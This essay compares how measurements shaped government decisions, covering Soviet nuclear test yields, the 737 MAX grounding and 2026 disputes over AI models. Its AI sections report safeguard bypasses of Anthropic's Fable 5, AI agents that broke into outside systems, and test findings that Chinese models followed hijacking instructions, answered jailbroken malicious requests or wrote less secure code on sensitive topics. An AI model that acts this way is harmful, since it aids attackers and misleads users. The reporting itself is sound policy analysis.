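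| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 630 |
| 0.2 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 175 |

Seismologists can find the right correction by using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and whose size depends much less on the temperature far below. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as high as the Rayleigh waves did. The two agreed best with a correction of about 0.35 for the Soviet site in the Arctic and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also slows P waves, and a separate calculation from their travel times gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk too.

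Even with the 0.45 correction, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest tests there at around 175 kilotons on average, and suggested that details of the rock or slight errors in the formula might explain the excess. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues calculated the magnitudes differently and used a correction of 0.35. Their results for the six largest Semipalatinsk tests from 1976 to 1986, printed by the Office of Technology Assessment, average 150 kilotons.

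### The charge that Moscow was cheating

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests reported several well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the unit's estimates needed correcting, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, but Evernden and Marsh say that officials set the 0.2 correction "by bureaucratic fiat".

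If the right correction was 0.45, subtracting only 0.2 made a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 310 kilotons. A military planner preparing for the worst can reasonably err on the high side, but a high estimate is a poor basis for an accusation. The Reagan administration nevertheless repeatedly used these estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The estimates also had a random error that officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or lower. A 200-kiloton test would be estimated at or below the 150-kiloton limit about one time in five, so random error could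 hide a single violation. It was unlikely to hide a programme of them, because five 200-kiloton tests in a row would all be estimated that low only about once in 2,500 times.

The correction was a more serious problem, because any error in it shifted every estimate in the same direction. If the United States had subtracted 0.45 when the correct value was 0.2, a series of 300-kiloton tests would have looked legal. Sceptics therefore had reasonable grounds for wanting a measurement at the Soviet site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough to verify the treaty.

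Uncertainty in the yield estimates was a reason to want better measurements, but it was not evidence of Soviet cheating. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same method put roughly as many American tests above it. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of its tests will have estimates above 150 kilotons because of measurement error.

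The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American warheads, also studied the pattern of Soviet tests and found it consistent with the limit. Its director told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of cheating. A weapons laboratory had little to gain from clearing Moscow, so its finding is more persuasive than those of van der Vink and Paine or the Office of Technology Assessment. Those two sources overlap, since van der Vink directed the Office's study. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban.

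The government seems to have enlarged its correction by May 1986, judging from the partly censored testimony of Paul Richards, a Columbia seismologist. Yet in March 1987 the president again reported a "likely violation" to Congress. When asked to explain this finding in June 1988, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating uncertainty in American measurements as evidence of a Soviet violation.

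### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. That October, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, told an American colleague that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers around Semipalatinsk. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *An appreciation* that this was an astonishing offer from a government that had refused inspections for decades.

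In late May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with no official role, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Some participants were wary. One seismologist told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) of a "strong suspicion" that Moscow had more than scientific reasons, but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

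When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed the project, there was strong opposition to opening the Soviet side alone. By then the Americans were already taking readings less than 200 kilometres from the test site. On 8 August Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, showed their first seismogram to the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union kept up its own halt. The Senate did not follow until 1992. The American government was slower to open its own side. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that October that it would not let the Soviet scientists visit the sites chosen for equipment in the United States, because the scientists did not represent their government.

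The Soviet Union was not testing in 1986, so the stations could not show whether earlier tests had been too large. They recorded earthquakes and small chemical explosions, which showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of the organisers, concludes that visits and demonstrations attract far more attention from governments than papers do. The organisers are judging their own work, but the House vote supports their conclusion.

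The White House opposed collecting seismic data inside the Soviet Union while complaining that such data did not exist. In negotiations over the 1988 defence budget, it rejected a proposal by members of Congress for 12 official seismic stations there, although Moscow seemed willing to host them. Around the same time, a Pentagon official told senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that stations on Soviet territory "would serve no practical purpose", and in the same submission called the existing data inadequate.

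### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can estimate the yield from the speed. The administration said that CORRTEX would be accurate to within 30% for tests above 50 kilotons. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

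CORRTEX also suited officials who did not want a total ban. It works only when the other side announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the government, wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded these limitations "as virtues", because time spent on the method would delay further restrictions. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that measuring one or two explosions on site would calibrate the Soviet test site. Ordinary seismic estimates would then be about as accurate as CORRTEX, without repeated on-site measurements.

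According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and proposed a shared experiment instead of arguing further about whose method was better. Each country would explode one nuclear device at its own site while both sides measured the yield there. They carried out the Nevada test in August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test in September.

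The *Washington Post* reported that the CORRTEX cables in Nevada gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, so the American test appeared to break the limit by Washington's preferred method. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials replied that the test was clearly under the limit. They were probably right, because the readings were within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, but they had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

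In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated the explosion's yield at 118 kilotons. They used Lg waves recorded at four stations within about 750 kilometres. These waves stay in the Earth's crust and so largely miss the deep hot rock.

The experiment could also expose past cheating, since a calibration applies to old recordings as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a government that had been testing above the limit was unlikely to have invited American instruments to its test site. The invitation was therefore evidence of compliance, of the kind Kydd describes in his theory of costly reassurance.

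In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions. Researchers could compare four of these with Lg waves recorded in Norway, and the seismic estimates fell within 30% of the announced yields. NORSAR (1989), the Norwegian seismic observatory, also found that Lg waves gave very stable magnitudes for Semipalatinsk tests. Four explosions are a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviet Union, the accused party, but the Norwegian recordings would have been hard to fake afterwards.

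In its February 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments agreed on detailed rules for checking each other's tests, and on 25 September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty.

### Measurements and the political thaw

Relations between the two governments had improved greatly by 1990, which does much to explain why the accusation ended then. Seismologists had shown by 1977 that the official correction was too small, yet the accusation lasted another 13 years. Without Gorbachev, no American would have lowered a cable into a Soviet test site. Moscow cooperated on American terms for its own reasons. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after 1987 his side mainly wanted "not to offend" the Americans, so as to reach agreements reducing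 strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe.

The thaw only partly explains the ratification. The Senate had held back in 1987 at least in part because members doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Once the government had on-site measurements and a procedure for obtaining more, no senator voted against the treaty. Most likely, the thaw let both sides take the measurements, and the measurements gave sceptical senators a reason to stop objecting. Friendlier relations might have brought ratification without the measurements, but the accusation of cheating would have been much harder to withdraw.

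The United States also gave up little by ratifying. Both countries had respected the limit for 14 years, and each had tested large warheads in the two years before it took effect. Even with accurate monitoring, the United States still refused a complete ban, which its weapons laboratories opposed. It went on testing until 1992, when Congress imposed a pause. In terms of the decision rule, the political gain from resisting a ban was still large after the gain from accusing Moscow had shrunk.

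### 1958, when new data made agreement harder

Thirty years before the joint experiment, the United States backed away from an agreement because of new measurements. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six of their allies met in Geneva to determine whether a ban on all nuclear tests could be verified. They concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspections of suspicious sites, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. President Eisenhower quickly offered to negotiate, and the nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn.

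The experts had relied heavily on a single American underground test. In October, just before the pause, the United States carried out several more in Nevada, and the seismic signals were weaker than expected. American officials concluded that the proposed network would be only as effective for explosions of about 20 kilotons as the experts had said it would be for five. When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation thought they were going back on a settled agreement and refused for months to discuss the data.

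American opponents of a ban soon added a second argument, that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavern. They said this would shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300. The Office of Technology Assessment later put the maximum at about 70, and judged that nobody could credibly hide an explosion above ten kilotons this way. The United States and the Soviet Union also could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

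The American scientists reported their measurements honestly, and a government that wants evidence must accept that some of it will be unwelcome. But they used explosions in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the signal, to predict how visible tests would be in the Soviet Union. In 1959 this error made Soviet tests look too easy to hide, and it later made them look too large. Even a correction of 0.35 would lower a 20-kiloton threshold based on Nevada to about seven kilotons at Semipalatinsk, though the formula is less reliable for small explosions.

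### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing 189. Investigators of the first crash had already found that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Nobody yet knew whether this had also happened in Ethiopia. French investigators received the flight recorders only on 14 March, after almost every major regulator had suspended MAX flights.

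| Date | Regulators that grounded or barred the 737 MAX | American position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia | The aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union, India | No basis for grounding it |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Grounded |

China was the first to ground the 737 MAX, although its airlines flew nearly 100 of them, more than any other country's. Its regulator pointed out that the two planes that crashed were both new and had crashed soon after take-off. The European regulator said it could not rule out a common cause.

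These regulators acted before they had data from the flight, but they had evidence from the aircraft's crash record. Airlines had flown the 737 MAX roughly half a million times. If a modern jet has a fatal crash about once in five million flights, the chance of two or more fatal crashes by then was about one in 200. These figures are rough, and the crashes could have been a coincidence, but two similar crashes made a design fault much more likely.

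China was also in a trade war with the United States, so grounding an American aircraft had an obvious political benefit. That benefit cannot explain why Britain, Australia and Singapore grounded it a day later.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, would let the aircraft fly until evidence linked the two crashes, whereas the Europeans would keep it grounded until a link was ruled out. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said on 12 March that its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify it. An internal FAA analysis after the Lion Air crash had already estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

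The evidence connecting the Ethiopian and Lion Air crashes came from satellites. Airliners continually broadcast their position and altitude. Ground receivers had picked up only part of the Ethiopian flight, but orbiting receivers run by the American company Aireon had captured more of it. On the morning of 13 March, Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said his experts had compared the new data with the Lion Air flight and found that both aircraft had climbed and dipped in a similar, abnormal way. He said this was not conclusive but was enough to cross a threshold, and closed Canadian airspace to the 737 MAX. The United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later. The FAA cited the refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off.

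By then Canada and the United States were nearly alone in letting the MAX fly, and the bans elsewhere made it worth less to their airlines. American politicians and cabin crew unions were also demanding a grounding, and Boeing recommended one that day. This pressure may well have been enough without the satellite data, but the FAA had said the day before what evidence it lacked, and it changed its decision within hours of getting it.

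The flight recorders soon confirmed the similarity. The FAA acted faster after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, grounding 171 of the aircraft the next day.

### Europe and China check the repairs themselves

When a country certifies a new aircraft from one of its own manufacturers, regulators elsewhere usually trust most of that work and do only a limited check. The 737 MAX damaged that trust because the FAA had approved the original design and left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees.

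In 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions for the aircraft's return to service. It would approve Boeing's changes itself, complete its own wider review of the design, wait until investigators understood both accidents, and make sure that pilots had proper training. The Chinese regulator similarly required approved design changes, trained pilots and clear conclusions about the accidents.

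The FAA let the aircraft fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. By then, Canada and EASA had carried out their own test flights. Canada allowed it back on 20 January 2021 and EASA a week later, both with requirements that the FAA had not imposed. For example, European and Canadian pilots could cut the power to the stick shaker, a cockpit warning, when a faulty sensor had set it off, because the constant shaking might distract them. EASA also temporarily barred one kind of high-precision approach. Boeing agreed to develop another source of data so that the software would no longer depend on only two sensors.

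EASA found no reason to reject the FAA's main conclusion. Its extra work changed the conditions of approval and let it tell European passengers that it had not simply taken the FAA's word. This was joint measurement, and Boeing was unusually cooperative because it could not sell its aircraft in Europe without supplying the data.

China took longer. Its regulator carried out a test flight in August 2021 and approved Boeing's changes that December, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023 and accepted no new deliveries until January 2024. The pandemic had cut demand for flights, so politics cannot be the whole reason, but the approval clearly did not determine when Boeing could sell again. In April 2025, during a new dispute over tariffs, Beijing told its airlines to stop taking Boeing aircraft, although nobody had discovered a new fault. It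 lifted the order the next month, when China and the United States called a truce.

### A quantity to measure and a tolerable cost

Governments in both disputes had agreed on what they needed to find out. The treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, so the Americans and Soviets could argue about the geology of the test sites without also arguing about what counted as a violation. Aviation regulators had no numerical limit for the 737 MAX, but they agreed that a common cause in both crashes would justify grounding it. In the Huawei dispute, officials never agreed on a comparable question. British officials asked whether they could contain the risk, while American officials asked whether anyone should trust a Chinese company.

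Agreeing on a quantity was not enough by itself, as China's second ban on Japanese seafood shows. The American reversals also caused little disruption. Ratifying the treaty required no change in American testing, and grounding the 737 MAX removed just over 70 aircraft from service at US airlines. When a change would have been more disruptive, as with a complete test ban, better measurements did not alter the American position.

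## When test results met government decisions about AI models

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest AI models, then lifted the order 18 days later. Washington and Moscow had agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons for nuclear tests, but nobody had set a comparable limit for AI models, so Anthropic and the officials disagreed about both how dangerous the models were and how much danger justified a ban. The same problem came up later that year in the argument over American use of Chinese models.

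### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

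Before Fable's launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. Late that afternoon the company received a letter placing both models under export controls. A US official confirmed that the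 Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The US government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

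The officials had a reasonable worry. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself considered the version without safeguards too risky to release to the public. Fable's safety therefore depended on its safeguards, and Amazon had just got past some of them. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

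Anthropic responded on 12 June that other public models could find the same software flaws, then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce it too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

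This kind of evidence can be very powerful because it changes the harm (H) in the decision rule instead of the probability of misuse. Suppose an attacker could do harm worth 100 with Fable but could do 95 of it with another model. Allowing Fable then adds only 5. If the benefit of allowing it is 10 and the political gain from banning it is 6, the decision threshold rises from 0.04 to (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8. The government would then allow Fable even if it thought misuse more likely than not, as long as it put the probability below 0.8.

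But the comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. If a later bypass unlocked abilities that no other public model had, the extra harm would be far greater. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that officials took Amazon's findings as a sign that such bypasses were imminent. Anthropic's tests could not rule that out, and the company expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

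Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on the narrower point. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the order, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). Many network defenders want access to these tools and so have a stake in the outcome, but they are well placed to judge whether a finding is routine.

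### What Anthropic showed and what it gave up

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, so it came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This order makes sense if officials also cared about who was using the model, because they knew who these users were. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

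By then Anthropic had produced new evidence, but it had also changed the product and made promises.

| What Anthropic supplied | What it was | What it could change in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of weaker models | Evidence | Officials' estimate of the extra harm from Fable |
| A new safeguard | A change to the product | The probability of misuse, and some of the benefit to ordinary users |
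| Access for government testers to the old and new safeguards | Evidence that officials could check | Officials' trust in the company's figures |
| Early access to future models, staff and computing power | Concessions | What officials gained by settling |

The new safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. Both figures measure detection of one already known technique, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has found yet. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable slightly less useful.

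Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of their view. Earlier that June, according to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

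Anthropic also committed to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse, set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. These commitments were useful to officials whether or not Fable was dangerous in June, but they are not evidence either way.

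The comparison with weaker models cannot have been enough on its own to end the order quickly, since Anthropic made that argument to officials on the first day. Officials may have needed two weeks to check it. However, if the comparison was right, the new classifier mostly blocked help that attackers could get elsewhere, so the government had little technical reason to wait for it. The government may have waited because a company's response to a minor flaw is some evidence of how it will respond to a serious one, and officials had complained about Anthropic's response. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, was harsher, calling the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in comments quoted by CyberScoop.

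The government changed its decision, and Fable came back with a stricter filter and a promise of earlier government access to its successors. The reasons for both decisions are harder to trace. The letter of 12 June gave no specifics, according to Anthropic, and the government's evidence at that point was verbal. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

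Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in presenting its model as safe. Anthropic was also dealing with its own government. Although relations were poor after the Pentagon's supply-chain designation that spring, the company could meet officials in Washington within days and work with government testers who already knew its models. A foreign developer would have found it much harder to get the same hearing.

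### Britain's access to American models

The export controls had treated allies the same as adversaries, and Britain ran into a similar problem in September. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Britain has no major developer of its own, so the institute depends mainly on American companies.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until American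 authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The stated aim was to make sure that American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. The concern is legitimate because each outside tester with early access to a model that can hack is one more place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But a senior American official gave Politico a simpler justification: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy can't have been consistent, since the institute had tested Fable's safeguards in June and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The justification also included no criticism of the institute's work, and the institute had published a joint assessment with CAISI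 two months earlier.

The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the reversal. Narayan mentioned a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

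None of these accounts mentions a new technical finding, but relations and circumstances had changed. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into outside systems, and on 9 October President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The break-ins were evidence that may have made a second testing institute look more useful, but they did not bear on whether Britain could keep a model secure.

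The dispute was mainly about timing. Washington had asked companies to delay British access, and a delay of a few weeks can push testing past a model's release, when the developer can no longer fix a flaw quietly. The reversal restored Britain's previous access, but no public rule protected it. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

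### How American tests of Chinese models enter the argument

When the American government tests Chinese models itself, it already trusts the tester, so the argument is about what the results imply. CAISI's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

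A company choosing a model for an automated assistant should take the first finding seriously. Lutnick drew the much broader conclusion that the evaluation "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested the products of only one developer in one country, so its results did not apply to French or South Korean models.

Politics also influenced which tests CAISI ran. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study leading Chinese models and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. According to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), CAISI had released five reports by August 2026 on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Readers can therefore learn more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of comparable American ones, though the directive doesn't make the measurements wrong. If officials did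 tell CAISI in June to stop publishing, the order evidently did not cover every Chinese model, because CAISI's July assessments of two of them are public.

The conclusion can also depend on the choice of measure. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model to perform at a similar level. A congressional report of November 2026 found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. The figures cover different models and dates, and the first measures the cost of reaching a level of performance while the second measures the price of tokens. A model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to finish a task. People can therefore cite the first figure to argue that Chinese models are a bad bargain, or the second to explain why American companies keep buying them.

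#### Kimi K3 in July 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced results that both sides could cite. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tests of writing code to exploit a known flaw, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

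The testers acknowledged that they ran only a few of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and that the simulated network had no defenders. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary user could get from the models.

An American company that wants to keep using Kimi K3 can cite the gap in ability, while an official who wants to restrict it can cite the weak safeguards. This is close to what Sarewitz called an excess of objectivity. The gap is also narrowing. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025.

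Weak safeguards are a poor argument for the popular proposal to ban American companies from using these models. The danger is that criminals or hostile states will use a model to attack someone, and they can download it whether or not American companies are allowed to use it. A ban on business use would address different risks, such as insecure code or hidden behaviour, which need different tests.

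#### From federal systems to private companies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone furthest. In an order that became public in October 2026, it told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Its reasons included DeepSeek's storage of data on servers in China and research that found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that these risks do not establish that DeepSeek passed on any government data.

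The order covers more than its main reason supports. It also bars services that other companies build on DeepSeek's models, even though such a company may run the model on an American server that sends nothing to China. Yet the order names only one developer, although CAISI had also found weak safeguards in models from Moonshot and Z.ai. Test results therefore do little to explain why the order includes those services or why it leaves out the other developers. The secretary must review the order every year, which at least provides a regular chance to consider new evidence.

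Proposals for wider restrictions met strong opposition over the summer. Officials considered declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, according to Just Security, and 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the administration to blacklist some Chinese companies to protect investment in American models. Restrictions would then bring a political benefit whether or not the Chinese models were risky. Yet OpenAI and Google, which would presumably benefit from this protection, later joined the letter.

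Despite its alarm, the US government apparently leaves open-weight models, including Chinese ones, out of its voluntary pre-release review of new models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

#### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs versions of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees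 that replacing one of them could take up to six months.

The chairmen compared the models with Huawei's equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They relied partly on government tests in which NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, had identified the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. They also cited an American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.

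The argument had changed since the DeepSeek evaluation. In 2025 Lutnick cited the weakness of a Chinese model as a reason not to rely on it, and in 2026 the chairmen cited the strength of Chinese models as a reason to restrict them. Both can be right, since a weak model may be a bad purchase and a strong one may be a threat. But if high and low scores lead to the same recommendation, the scores do not decide it. The chairmen had also reached their view by April, when they opened the inquiry and said that Airbnb and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

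Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, agreed with the chairmen's proposal to build American open-weight models but found their account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen warned that ordinary evaluations might not detect the problems in Chinese models. Uren replied that this is presumably true of any AI system. If tests cannot detect the problems, no developer, Chinese or American, could use test results to clear its models of suspicion.

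The chairmen cite more specific evidence in the report, from independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Cursor's customers have good reason to care, and anyone can repeat the test. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees also conceded that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The technology scholar Samm Sacks, quoted by Semafor, had similarly argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model.

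The chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Congress has not enacted this, but the inquiry has already had some effect. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Canadian phone companies had dropped Huawei in much the same way. Cursor may also have had a commercial motive, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops a competing model, Grok.

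So far, the tests have helped to change the reasons American officials give for their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Federal civilian agencies cannot use DeepSeek, but private companies can still use any Chinese model.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea treated DeepSeek as a privacy law issue and settled it in ten weeks. Shortly after the chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission asked the company how it handled users' data. In mid-February DeepSeek accepted the commission's advice to suspend new downloads and acknowledged that it had not fully taken South Korean law into account. People who had already installed the app could keep using it.

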